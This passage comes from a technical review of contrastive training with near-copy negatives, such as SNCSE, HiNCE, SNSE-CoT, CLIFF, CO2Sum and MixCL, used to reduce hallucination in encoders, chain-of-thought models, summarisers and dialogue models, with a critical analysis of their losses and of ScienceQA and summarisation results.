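BML's benefit was small and inconsistent. Removing BML lowered the average by 0.56 points with BERT-base and 0.15 with RoBERTa-base. Deng and colleagues also tried starting the grouping at three points in training, using RoBERTa-base. BML helped at one of them (77.98 with BML against 77.83 without it) and hurt at the other two (77.02 against 77.43, and 77.30 against 77.46). They didn't test BML against its one-sided version.

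### A gentle push without an interval

Wang, Zhi and colleagues protect near copies in another way, by giving them their own temperature. Their loss, HiNCE, puts the near copies back into the softmax:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HiNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau_1}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{\cos(h,h_j)/\tau_1} + e^{\cos(h,h_j^-)/\tau_2}\right)}$$

Here $h_j$ runs over the sentences in the batch and $h_j^-$ over their near copies with replaced content words. The higher temperature $\tau_2$ reduces the near copies' weight. At a temperature of 0.05, the term for the illustration's soft negative at 0.9 is about 66 million, against 485 million for the positive. At 0.08, the value that Wang, Zhi and colleagues chose when adding their negatives to SimCSE, the soft negative's term is about 77,000. Its share of the softmax drops from 12% to roughly 0.02%, and the push on it from 2.4 to 0.002.

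That is close to the 0.001 in SNCSE, and the results follow the same order. On the development set, the encoder scored 84.99 without near copies, 83.07 with near copies treated as ordinary negatives, and 85.83 with HiNCE. Results improved as $\tau_2$ rose to about 0.08, then levelled off.

HiNCE has no interval. Its push weakens as a near copy moves away, but nothing pulls the near copy back. It still beats both alternatives, which suggests that the gentle push explains much of SNCSE's success and the outer limit explains less. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different near copies and HiNCE also encodes its near copies with more random noise.

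*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* also supports giving near copies a separate loss term. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to match words with dictionary definitions, using rule-made hard negatives. The separate term pushed each negative with a fixed strength, regardless of batch size. With this term, the encoder scored a correct definition above a negated one 98% of the time, up from 53%. Moving the same negatives into InfoNCE made the encoder substantially worse at telling right pairs from wrong ones.

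The term did not improve the encoder's retrieval. The right definition was among its top ten results 65.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% without hard negatives, and for paraphrases of short phrases the figure fell from 65.5% to 62.3%. Mohr and colleagues used one seed, so the smaller difference means little. But rejecting a false definition and finding the right one seem to be separate skills.

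### How far apart a sentence and its negation should be

Newer encoders still have the problem that SNCSE was designed to fix. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested nine of them on the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", along with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Eight scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally.

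Cao also points out that on the 0-to-1 scale used for the human ratings behind these tests, 0.6 means two sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, while 0 means they are about different topics. A sentence and its negation fit somewhere around 0.6. An encoder that puts them as far apart as two unrelated sentences will therefore score lower, however well it detects negation.

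This is much of the reason for a limit. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, training an encoder without one, using negations as full negatives, lowered the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39. The encoder's average score on sentence similarity also fell, from 80.28 to 77.49.

The human rating scale is the wrong guide for hallucination, because a summary that says TechCorp beat expectations when it missed them is wrong even if it is about the right company. Researchers who need a model to pick the one correct text often push near copies away harder. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) trains a model to match images with detailed captions and increases the margin for a wrong caption the more it resembles the right one. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a multilingual encoder, trains on near copies such as "It was carrying 12 special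 mission units" in place of "a special mission unit". Its contrastive loss subtracts a margin from the correct translation's score, so the translation has to outscore the alternatives by more. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) penalises an image-matching model when a caption and its negated version are too similar, but not when they are too far apart.

Some negatives are not really wrong, which is a different reason to limit how far the loss pushes them, and this reason does apply to hallucination. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) tested a loss that stops pushing a negative once it scores a set margin below the positive. On web data, where some negatives also fit the image, this limit gave better results on a separate retrieval test. With labels that identified the true negatives, pushing without a limit worked better. Rule-made edits are closer to the web data because some of them leave the text true.

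## Soft negatives in multimodal chain-of-thought training

Unlike SNCSE, which only compares sentences, SNSE-CoT trains a model to write them. Zheng and colleagues built it by adding BML to Multimodal-CoT, a system that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering science questions. If soft negatives reduce hallucination, SNSE-CoT should hallucinate less than Multimodal-CoT.

They tested it only on ScienceQA, which comes from *Learn to Explain* (2022). It has about 21,000 multiple-choice questions, most with a lecture and an explanation. Of these, 12,726 are for training, and the rest are split equally between validation and testing. GPT-3 gained 19 points on these questions when given the correct explanations, but only 1.2 points from writing its own.

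### How false reasoning misleads a small model

Small models can answer less accurately when they reason first. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a text-only model with 223 million parameters on ScienceQA. It got 80.40% of the questions right when it answered directly, but 67.86% when it wrote a rationale before the answer. Using separate models to write the rationale and answer the question raised accuracy only to 70.53%.

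Yet the rationales scored 91.76 out of 100 against the correct ones on ROUGE-L, a common measure of how much wording two texts share in the same order. Zhang and colleagues then looked at 50 of the wrong answers and found a hallucinated rationale in 64% of them. One was the magnet question, where the model wrote "south" for "north" and concluded "repel".

The model could not see the magnets in the picture. Adding a caption barely improved accuracy (71.12%). Multimodal-CoT, which uses features taken directly from the image, raised accuracy to 84.91% and corrected 20 of the 32 hallucinated rationales (62.5%).

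### One model reasons and another answers

SNSE-CoT keeps this design. A reasoning model reads the question, any accompanying text, the answer options and the image, and writes a rationale. An answering model then reads the same inputs and the rationale, and picks an option. The two models have the same architecture but separate weights.

Inside each model, the encoder of T5 (a language model that turns one text into another) produces a vector for every token of the input. DETR, a model built to detect objects, turns the image into another set of vectors. Cross-attention then lets each text token collect information from the parts of the image that are relevant to it:

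$$\hat H_v = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_Q H_l)(W_K H_v)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_V H_v$$

Here $H_l$ holds the text vectors, $H_v$ holds the image vectors, $d$ is the length of each vector, and the $W$ matrices are trainable. The softmax gives each token a set of weights that add up to one over the image vectors. For example, the token "magnets" could have most of its weight on the vectors for the two magnets.

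A gate then decides how much of this visual information to mix into the text:

$$\sigma = \text{sigmoid}(W_l H_l + W_v \hat H_v)$$

$$H = (1-\sigma)\cdot H_l + \sigma\cdot \hat H_v$$

The gate $\sigma$ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each number in each vector. If the text value is 0.2, the image value is 0.8 and the gate is 0.25, the mixed value is 0.35. T5's decoder generates the rationale or the answer from the mixed vectors $H$.

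Only the reasoning model trains with soft negatives. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BML}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$, a hundred times the weight that SNCSE uses for BERT. The margins are the same as in SNCSE, 0.1 and 0.3. The answering model trains on the ordinary next-token loss alone.

Soft negatives do not fix this design's mismatch between training and testing. The answering model trains on correct rationales but must use generated ones at test time, so it is not trained to detect bad ones. *From Stages to States* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) criticises two-stage systems in general for this mismatch.

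### Can the loss reach the generator?

To compute BML, Zheng and colleagues turn each rationale $R$ into a single vector:

$$E_R = \text{emb}(R), \qquad h = \max(W_R E_R + b_R)$$

They describe emb as the encoder's embedding layer. $W_R$ and $b_R$ are trainable. The maximum presumably runs over the tokens, so that texts of any length give vectors of the same size. The anchor is the rationale the model generates, the positive is the correct rationale, and the soft negatives are edited copies of the correct one.

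The problem is that generated text consists of discrete words. Suppose the model gives "south" a probability of 0.50 and "north" 0.45, so it writes "south". Raising "north" to 0.46 doesn't change the text, so $h$ and the loss don't change either, and the gradient for those probabilities is zero. BML could still adjust $W_R$, $b_R$ and the embedding table, which T5's encoder and decoder share, but it couldn't train the decoder to prefer "north" in this sentence, which is what it is meant to do.

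One way around this is to replace the embedding of the chosen word with the average of all word embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities, so that any change in probability changes $h$. Zheng and colleagues don't mention this or any other solution. They also don't say whether the model writes its rationale freely during training or predicts each token from the correct ones before it. The instructions for the released code, *SNSE CoT*, don't make this clear either.

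A second problem arises if "embedding layer" has its usual meaning, a table with one fixed vector per token. T5 adds no information about word order at that point, so the maximum over tokens depends only on which tokens occur in the text. The full magnet rationale includes the sentence "Every magnet has two poles, called north and south," so changing one "north" to "south" later in the rationale leaves the set of tokens unchanged. The correct rationale and its soft negative then get the same vector, and BML stays at 0.1 with no gradient. On this reading, the loss would provide no training signal for the error that the paper uses to motivate it, though it would still provide one for edits that introduce a new word or digit. The problem goes away if emb instead means the output of the whole encoder, which takes context into account.

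It isn't clear that BML trains the generator in the way the method's explanation requires, so a comparison with and without BML is especially important.

### Accuracy on ScienceQA

Zheng and colleagues report higher accuracy than Multimodal-CoT at both model sizes and on every type of question:

| Questions | Multimodal-CoT, 223M | SNSE-CoT, 223M | Gain | Multimodal-CoT, 738M | SNSE-CoT, 738M | Gain |
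|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.91 | 87.46 | 2.55 | 91.68 | 94.48 | 2.80 |
| Natural science | 87.52 | 90.05 | 2.53 | 95.91 | 96.80 | 0.89 |
| Social science | 77.17 | 78.85 | 1.68 | 82.00 | 90.33 | 8.33 |
| Language science | 85.82 | 89.09 | 3.27 | 90.82 | 93.09 | 2.27 |
| With an image | 82.90 | 84.78 | 1.88 | 88.80 | 93.36 | 4.56 |
| With no image or text context | 86.83 | 90.38 | 3.55 | 92.89 | 94.08 | 1.19 |

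The overall gains come to 108 and 119 more correct answers. The larger model made a third fewer errors than Multimodal-CoT and beat every other system in the comparison, including a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA combined with GPT-4, which scored 92.53%.

Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. But the paper uses a single random seed. It also takes the Multimodal-CoT scores from the earlier publication instead of retraining that system in the same code, so the reported gain includes the effect of any other difference between the two setups.

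The starting model is one possible difference. In the paper, it is UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, and training lasts up to 20 epochs. The commands in *SNSE CoT* use FLAN-T5, 50 epochs and image captions. Multimodal-CoT scored 85.85% and 93.02% when Zhang and colleagues started from FLAN-T5. Against those scores, SNSE-CoT's gains would shrink to 1.61 and 1.46 points. The model sizes in the paper match UnifiedQA's, so the published runs probably used it, but anyone following the released commands would run a different experiment.

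Zheng and colleagues conclude from the 4.56-point gain on image questions that contrastive learning helped the model understand images. The smaller model doesn't fit this explanation, because its gain on image questions was below its average gain and its biggest gain was on questions with no image or other context. Scores for individual subjects are also unstable. *MIND* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists a later version of the smaller Multimodal-CoT, with a different starting model and image encoder, at 92.35% on social science, up from 77.17% for the original, while the overall score hardly changed (85.31%).

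The runs without image features are more informative. Removing the features cut SNSE-CoT's accuracy to 75.41% for the smaller model and 85.84% for the larger. The paper doesn't compare these results with Multimodal-CoT's, but the smaller Multimodal-CoT scored 70.53% without image features. The smaller SNSE-CoT therefore leads by 4.88 points, nearly twice its lead when both models use the features. The lead is 2.67 points on image questions and 11.58 on questions without any context.

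A model that gets no image of the magnets can't learn from soft negatives which pole is which. Most of this gain must therefore come from something else, such as better recall of facts and units, or some unrelated difference between the two training setups. Even with this gain, the text-only SNSE-CoT scores 75.41%, below the 80.40% of the text-only model that answers without a rationale.

### The search over weights and margins

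Zheng and colleagues tried four values for each setting: the weight $\lambda$ at 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1; the smallest gap $\alpha$ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3; and the largest gap $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 2. They report that a very small weight limits the benefit, a very large one can make results worse, and $\alpha$ matters more than $\beta$.

The run with $\lambda = 0$ is the most useful comparison because it uses the same code with BML switched off, so it should be the baseline in the main table. It appears only in a plot of the search, and the paper never states its score or how far it was from the published Multimodal-CoT. The paper also doesn't state whether the search used the validation or test questions. If it used the test questions, picking the best of many settings would inflate the result a little.

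Swapping $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shifts BML by a constant but doesn't change its gradient, so a run with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ should train the model exactly as the chosen settings do. The search therefore happens to include a check on noise, since the margins wouldn't explain any difference in accuracy between those two runs.

### Accuracy and false reasoning

The paper's conclusion opens by mentioning hallucination, but the paper only measures answer accuracy, which can differ a good deal from the accuracy of the rationales. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Multimodal-CoT with image features. Five of the correct answers had a wrong rationale, and every incorrect answer had some mistake in its reasoning. Half of those mistakes were factual, mostly misread maps and miscounted objects. These proportions suggest that around 24% of the smaller model's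 rationales contained a mistake, although only 15% of its answers were wrong (its accuracy was 84.91%). This estimate is rough because the sample is small. Still, a method could raise accuracy by 2.55 points without reducing the number of false rationales, or reduce them a lot without much effect on accuracy.

The examples in the paper show both kinds of mismatch. In one question, the choices for the temperature on a warm, sunny day are 26°C and 26°F. Multimodal-CoT generated a rationale that gave 26°F as the answer but also said that 26°F is too cold. SNSE-CoT generated a correct rationale, which gave 26°C and said that 26°F is too cold. The answering model still picked 26°F, so correcting the hallucination did not improve the result on the paper's measure.

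Another question shows particles spreading through a membrane until there are four on each side. SNSE-CoT gave some of the starting numbers correctly where Multimodal-CoT had not, but both models generated rationales with five particles on each side at the end. Both then chose the correct answer, so scoring only the answer does not penalize their false rationales. On a map question, SNSE-CoT made the kind of correction it was designed for, naming the Pacific Ocean where Multimodal-CoT had named the Indian Ocean.

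Fluency is not measured either. On a question about an advertisement, SNSE-CoT correctly identified an appeal to emotion, then continued "It uses the product to of adventure", but the answering model chose "reason". Multimodal-CoT produced nearly the same broken sentence, so soft negatives probably didn't cause it, but no score shows whether they made such sentences more or less common.

Zheng and colleagues computed ROUGE-L only to choose which version of the reasoning model to keep during training. This is an odd choice for a method meant to stop a model from relying on shared wording. The correct magnet rationale has about 150 words. The hallucinated one has the wrong pole, the wrong rule and the wrong conclusion, but it shares nearly all of those words and scores about 97, as high as Multimodal-CoT's average of 96.97 over the whole dataset. Choosing by ROUGE-L therefore can't do much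 to favour a version of the model that gets the pole right.

The embedding plots support SNSE-CoT less strongly than they appear to. Its outputs were generally closer to the correct rationales than Multimodal-CoT's, except for a few that soft negatives seemed to have pushed away. But the plotted vectors come from the layer that BML trained to place SNSE-CoT's outputs near the correct text. Multimodal-CoT had no such training, so the comparison favours SNSE-CoT. The plots also use t-SNE, which distorts distances, so it is hard to tell how serious the exceptions are.

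### A later test of the same idea

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of SNSE-CoT. The closest is *MIND*, by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, which also starts from Multimodal-CoT, uses the same two model sizes and tests on ScienceQA, but doesn't compare its results with SNSE-CoT's. A large language model wrote its wrong rationales, so they are hard negatives rather than small edits. Its contrastive loss is a triplet loss with a margin of 0.2.

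In each training step, the program samples several correct and several wrong rationales. The loss compares the prediction's average similarity to the correct rationales furthest from it with its average similarity to the wrong rationales closest to it. The prediction's embedding comes from the network's internal output rather than finished text, so the gradient can reach the generator.

The loss made almost no difference. Adding it to the basic system raised accuracy from 90.29% to 90.36%, or three more correct answers. Adding it to the rest of the training raised accuracy from 92.15% to 92.29%, or six more. These are single runs, so the effect could easily be zero. Small edits and a two-sided margin may also work better, or the stronger baseline may have left less to gain. That baseline used better image features, better captions and 200 epochs of training, and without any negatives it already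 scored 2.8 points above the smaller SNSE-CoT.

Wrong rationales did help when the answering model got them as input and had to produce the correct rationale and answer. Training this way on correct rationales alone gave 91.20%, and mixing in wrong ones raised this to 92.29%. This directly addresses the mismatch between training and testing, since it exposes the model to bad reasoning during training.

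Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested how much that matters by feeding wrong rationales to Multimodal-CoT and *MIND* on 100 questions. Multimodal-CoT's accuracy fell from 84% to between 34% and 66%, depending on the type of error, while *MIND*'s stayed between 88% and 93%. They also had a larger model grade the rationales for correctness out of 10, which is closer to measuring hallucination than anything in the SNSE-CoT paper. On ScienceQA, Multimodal-CoT scored 7.49 and *MIND*'s reasoning model scored 8.01. That improvement comes from the whole training procedure, including many extra correct rationales, so it can't be credited to the contrastive loss.

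Newer work on false reasoning has mostly stopped using embeddings. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) uses feedback from stronger models to correct a model's reasoning, then trains the model to prefer the corrected version to the original with a preference loss like DPO. This loss is computed from word probabilities, so the gradient problem doesn't arise. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) detect the steps where the reasoning drifts and intervene while the model is writing, without retraining it.

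The evidence is stronger for the idea that a good negative should be nearly right. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), a specially trained model writes coherent reasoning that reaches a wrong conclusion, mostly through subtle errors of knowledge. Training on these negatives beat every alternative across three models and seven benchmarks. Models trained on less carefully made negatives often did worse than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

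### ScienceQA in 2026

Current models have surpassed the scores of 87.46% and 94.48%. Yu, Ma and colleagues tested several on ScienceQA without training them on its questions. Kimi-K3 scored 98.33%, Gemini-3.5-Flash 98.30%, Claude Opus 5 98.16% and GPT-5.6-Sol 97.88%. Their own method, in which a single 9-billion-parameter model repeatedly revises its reasoning, reached 98.37% in its best round.

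Splitting reasoning and answering between two models no longer helps either. When Yu, Ma and colleagues applied the Multimodal-CoT recipe to three recent Qwen models, all three scored slightly lower on ScienceQA than with ordinary fine-tuning (95.68% against 96.11% for the smallest). On M³CoT, a harder collection of science, commonsense and mathematics questions, the recipe lowered the strongest Qwen model's score from 84.73% to 75.93%. The original small system also does poorly on other datasets. *Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of different datasets* (2025) reports 32% on A-OKVQA, which needs everyday knowledge about pictures, and 14.3% on questions about charts.

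ScienceQA has little room left to show an improvement like SNSE-CoT's in a current model. Kimi-K3 gets about 71 of the 4,241 test questions wrong, which is fewer than SNSE-CoT's gains of 108 and 119 questions.

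## Training summarisers and dialogue models against false text

By 2021, three years before SNSE-CoT, summarisation researchers were training models against false text and measuring the effect on hallucination. Summaries suit this research because a checker can compare each claim with the source document. Most of this work uses hard negatives rather than soft ones.

### What summarisation models invent

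For CLIFF, Cao and Wang first had two annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries generated by BART and PEGASUS. The models had been trained on two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DM (CNN and Daily Mail). XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries in new wording, while the summaries in CNN/DM stay closer to the article.

The annotators marked intrinsic errors, which distort something in the article, and extrinsic errors, which add something that neither the article nor Wikipedia supports. They labelled an added detail "world knowledge" rather than an error if Wikipedia confirmed it. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's had at least one extrinsic error. These figures are approximate because the annotators often disagreed at first (their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

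Models also gave a low probability to the first token of a name they invented. One BART summary mentioned Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City. "Wayne" was not in the article but was correct, and the model gave it a probability of 0.92. "Manchester City" was an error, and its first token had a probability of only 0.10. Later tokens in a wrong name tend to have high probabilities, so only the first token's probability is useful for detecting the error.

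### Six false versions of one summary

Cao and Wang used these findings to design their negative samples. Their example is a summary about a short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now recovering.

| Method | How it works | Part of the false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | found emaciated in **Bettisfield** |
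| Mask-and-fill, names | Blank out a name and let BART fill the gap without the article | found emaciated in **a field in South Yorkshire** |
| Mask-and-fill, relations | Blank out two linked phrases and fill both | found **dead** in **London** |
| Regeneration from a name | Keep the text before a name and let a summariser with access to the article write the rest | found emaciated in **Nottinghamshire** |
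| Regeneration from a relation | Do the same from the first of two linked phrases | found **in the grounds of a former coal mine** |
| Low-confidence output | Keep a summariser's own summary if it was unsure of a name or number | **an injured golden owl** found in a former coal mine in **Lancashire** |

The entity swap resembles the rule-based edits in SNSE-CoT. The low-confidence summary shares much less wording with the correct one, but it is a mistake a summariser really made.

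None of these methods checks that the result is false. Filled and regenerated summaries only need to contain a new name or relation to count as negatives. For low-confidence output, the program looks for a name or number whose first token has a probability below 0.21. This rule matched the annotators' error labels fairly well on XSum (an F1 score of 74 out of 100) but poorly on CNN/DM (40), so many of the CNN/DM negatives may have been correct summaries.

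### Comparing summaries inside the decoder

CLIFF adds a contrastive loss to the usual next-token loss and weights the two equally. It embeds a summary by averaging the decoder's last-layer outputs over all tokens and passing the result through a small extra network.

The contrastive loss has the same form as InfoNCE. Each positive pair consists of the correct summary and a paraphrase made by translating it into German and back. Each takes a turn as the anchor, with the other as the positive. The negatives are false summaries of the same article, five per article for XSum and four for CNN/DM.

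All of these texts exist before the training step, so the gradient can reach the decoder. This avoids the main doubt about SNSE-CoT, whose loss depends on text the model generates. But CLIFF's contrastive term only separates internal representations, so it doesn't directly make "Bettisfield" less probable.

CLIFF sets the temperature $\tau$ to 1, which is very high for this kind of loss. A false summary with a similarity of 0.9 then counts only 1.8 times as much as an unrelated one with a similarity of 0.3, compared with about 160,000 times as much at SNCSE's temperature of 0.05. CLIFF therefore gives near copies little extra weight, and one might expect random negatives to do almost as well.

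### What CLIFF improved

Cao and Wang compared CLIFF with unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of every word in a negative sample. On XSum, BART with ordinary training scored 33.09 on QuestEval and 37.14 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

| Negatives | CLIFF, QuestEval | CLIFF, ROUGE-L | Unlikelihood, QuestEval | Unlikelihood, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
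| Other summaries in the batch | 33.18 | 36.76 | – | – |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 35.60 | 32.90 | 34.96 |
| Mask-and-fill, names | 33.32 | 36.02 | 33.21 | 33.89 |
| Mask-and-fill, relations | 33.35 | 35.86 | 33.18 | 34.56 |
| Regeneration from a name | 33.15 | 36.32 | 32.41 | 37.08 |
| Regeneration from a relation | 33.22 | 36.21 | 30.86 | 37.18 |
| Low-confidence output | 33.35 | 36.19 | 32.01 | 32.04 |

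CLIFF beat unlikelihood training with every type of negative, but its best gain over ordinary training was 0.26 points, and ROUGE-L fell by about a point. PEGASUS's score rose more on XSum, from 32.50 to 33.21 with low-confidence summaries as negatives, but its ROUGE-L fell from 39.07 to 38.18. For BART on CNN/DM, no single type of negative added more than 0.11 points, and ROUGE-L rose slightly.

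QuestEval is only a rough measure of false text in summaries. On XSum, its correlation with the share of tokens that annotators marked as wrong was only −0.43, although the other automatic measures did worse. These included FactCC, a classifier that predicts whether the source supports a summary. Reranking picks the candidate summary with the best FactCC score, so it raised that score from 23.92 to 38.45. The QuestEval score fell slightly, and Cao and Wang found that reranking sometimes chose summaries with peculiar words. A separate error-correction model had almost no effect, scoring 33.12 on QuestEval.

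The human comparison is more informative. Three judges compared summaries of 100 XSum articles with summaries from ordinary training. The figures are percentages of summaries, and the rest were ties.

| Method | More factual | Less factual | More informative | Less informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 23.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 26.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
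| CLIFF, other summaries in the batch | 21.7 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 31.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |

CLIFF with low-confidence summaries as negatives did best on factuality, but all four methods made summaries less informative more often than more informative. On CNN/DM, CLIFF improved both factuality and informativeness. Random summaries from the batch worked as well there as low-confidence ones, making 20.7% of summaries more factual, compared with 20.0% for low-confidence ones. This may be partly due to the high temperature and the doubtful CNN/DM negatives.

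CLIFF also replaced errors with correct facts more often than unlikelihood training or reranking did. For example, when an article quoted a tweet about "the UDR", BART with ordinary training expanded this to "Ulster Unionist Party", while the CLIFF-trained model correctly wrote "Ulster Defence Regiment".

The judges did not rate fluency, but Cao and Wang mention that CLIFF produced more nonsense and repetition without the small network between the decoder and the contrastive loss. Applying the loss directly to the decoder's outputs seems to damage the states used to generate text.

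### Penalising only the words that changed

Unlikelihood training has a problem with near copies. For a false summary $y'$ of an article $x$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)\big)$$

Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of all the words that the false summary shares with the correct one. In the entity-swapped owl summary, these are the words up to "emaciated in". Next-token training raises the probability of the same words. With equal weights, the combined loss for one such word is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so training would pull the probability towards 0.5 even for words that the model should be sure of.

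This may be why unlikelihood training lowered ROUGE-L so much with some negatives. It can't be the whole explanation, because regenerated summaries also keep the correct opening words, and using them as negatives barely changed ROUGE-L but lowered QuestEval.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, met a similar conflict when they applied an existing margin loss to whole summaries. They found it unstable because most words in the two texts were the same. Their version covers only the set of positions $R$ where a word has changed:

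$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dec}} = \max\Big(0,\; \eta + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\big[\log p(y^-_i) - \log p(y_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct word, $y^-_i$ is the false one and $\eta$ is the margin. In the magnet example, where the model gave "south" a probability of 0.50 and "north" 0.45, a margin of 1 would make the loss 1.11. The loss would apply only to the word that determines whether the sentence is true, and it would reach zero once "north" was about 2.7 times as probable as "south". Because of that limit, the false words are effectively soft negatives, although the loss does not narrow the gap if it becomes too wide.

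*CO2Sum* chooses which words to change by deleting pieces of the summary and using a small language model to find the short fragment that best predicts the next sentence of the article. It treats the words in that fragment as the important facts and replaces them with similar words from the article. A second loss, with no margin, trains the encoder to place the article closer to the correct summary than to the false one.

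Liu, Wu and colleagues tested both losses together on BART. They measured factuality with QuestEval and with QAGS, which generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers.

| Collection and training | QAGS | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM, ordinary | 70.15 | 30.68 | 41.83 |
| CNN/DM, *CO2Sum* | 73.87 | 30.73 | 40.53 |
| XSum, ordinary | 13.19 | 15.57 | 34.63 |
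| XSum, *CO2Sum* | 13.48 | 16.86 | 31.43 |

The method raised QAGS scores mainly on CNN/DM and QuestEval scores mainly on XSum, so the results on where it improves factuality differ by measure. Liu, Wu and colleagues call the loss of ROUGE "a little drop", which understates the 3.2-point loss on XSum. They report no human ratings of factuality or fluency.

With the decoder loss alone, limiting the loss to the changed words raised the QAGS score on CNN/DM to 73.22, from 71.57 when the loss covered every word. This roughly doubled the improvement over ordinary training.

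### Mixing false spans into dialogue

*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies a method called MixCL to chatbots that answer from memory and so have no source document to contradict. Three experts checked 200 BART replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which people discuss topics using Wikipedia, and classed 24% as intrinsic hallucinations and 27% as extrinsic.

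These figures are not comparable with Cao and Wang's, because the terms mean different things. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions.

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it |
| Cao and Wang | Garbles content from the article | Neither the article nor Wikipedia supports it |
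| Sun, Shi and colleagues | Is factually wrong | Is irrelevant or out of context |

Sun, Shi and colleagues class a wrong birthday for a celebrity as an intrinsic hallucination. If a summariser added that birthday to its summary of an article that doesn't give one, it would be extrinsic under both the usual definition and Cao and Wang's. A correct birthday would still be extrinsic under the usual definition, but Cao and Wang would count it as world knowledge. Earlier studies reviewed by Li, Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the unsupported names in summaries were factually correct, so this difference affects many cases.

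MixCL gets some of its negatives from a search tool, which finds Wikipedia passages that resemble the correct one but don't answer the user. The model writes the rest, and a program keeps those that the correct passage doesn't support.

The next step, span mixing, turns these negatives into near copies of the correct passage. The program replaces a phrase in the correct passage with a phrase of the same type from the negative. For example, the correct passage about the footballer Thierry Henry describes him as born and raised in Paris, and the program can replace "Paris" with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". It also swaps other parts of a sentence, such as noun phrases, so that the negatives include irrelevant content.

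The loss treats the two kinds of token in the mixed text $\tilde z$ differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = -\sum_{j}\big[\phi_j \log p(\tilde z_j) + (1-\phi_j)\log(1-p(\tilde z_j))\big]$$

The label $\phi_j$ is 1 for tokens from the correct passage and 0 for tokens from the negative. This is next-token training on the true words and unlikelihood training on the false ones, so it avoids the conflict over shared words. The loss has no margin and never compares two texts. A small flaw is that once the text contains "Montreal, Quebec", the word "Canada" is a good continuation, but training lowers its probability too.

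Sun, Shi and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Knowledge-F1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the Wikipedia sentence a person used, and reply F1 measures the overlap with that person's reply. These scores are for topics that appear in the training data.

| Version | Knowledge-F1 | Reply F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MixCL | 22.3 | 21.6 |
| Without model-written negatives | 21.7 | 21.3 |
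| With random negatives | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Without the mixed loss | 19.1 | 21.0 |

Removing the mixed loss lowered Knowledge-F1 by 3.2 points, or by 1.1 points on topics that were new to the model. This doesn't isolate the effect of false text, because the mixed loss also trains the model on the true words of the Wikipedia passage, which should by itself raise overlap with that passage. With random negatives, the model kept 1.7 of the 3.2 points. The harder negatives account for the other 1.5, but Knowledge-F1 would hardly change if an otherwise matching sentence gave the wrong birthplace.

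The human ratings are better evidence. Three experts judged 89% of MixCL's replies on familiar topics factually correct, against 76% of BART's, and 87% against 82% on new topics. They also rated MixCL's replies as more humanlike, which covers fluency and naturalness, with scores out of 2 of 1.77 against 1.58 on familiar topics and 1.47 against 1.40 on new ones. This is one of the few results here in which factuality and fluency both improved. The ratings cover 100 replies of each kind, and MixCL also had extra training on Wikipedia, so not all of the gain comes from negative samples. A BART system that looked up Wikipedia passages was as accurate on familiar topics (89%) and more accurate on new ones (91%), although retrieval makes replies slower.

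### Close to the correct text or close to the model's errors

A negative can be hard because it differs from the correct text in only a few words, or because the model is likely to generate it.

*CO2Sum* provides the clearest evidence that negatives work better when they differ only slightly from the original text. Its QAGS score on CNN/DM was 73.22 with 15% of the words replaced, 71.43 with 30%, and 69.79 with 40%, which is slightly below the 70.15 of ordinary training. The SNSE-CoT experiments did not show this benefit from small edits. The choice of words also mattered. The score was 70.72 when random words were replaced, 72.17 when names were replaced, and 72.82 when the language model picked the words. Making new negatives during training added another 0.40 points, in line with the benefit that Zheng and colleagues found from varying them.

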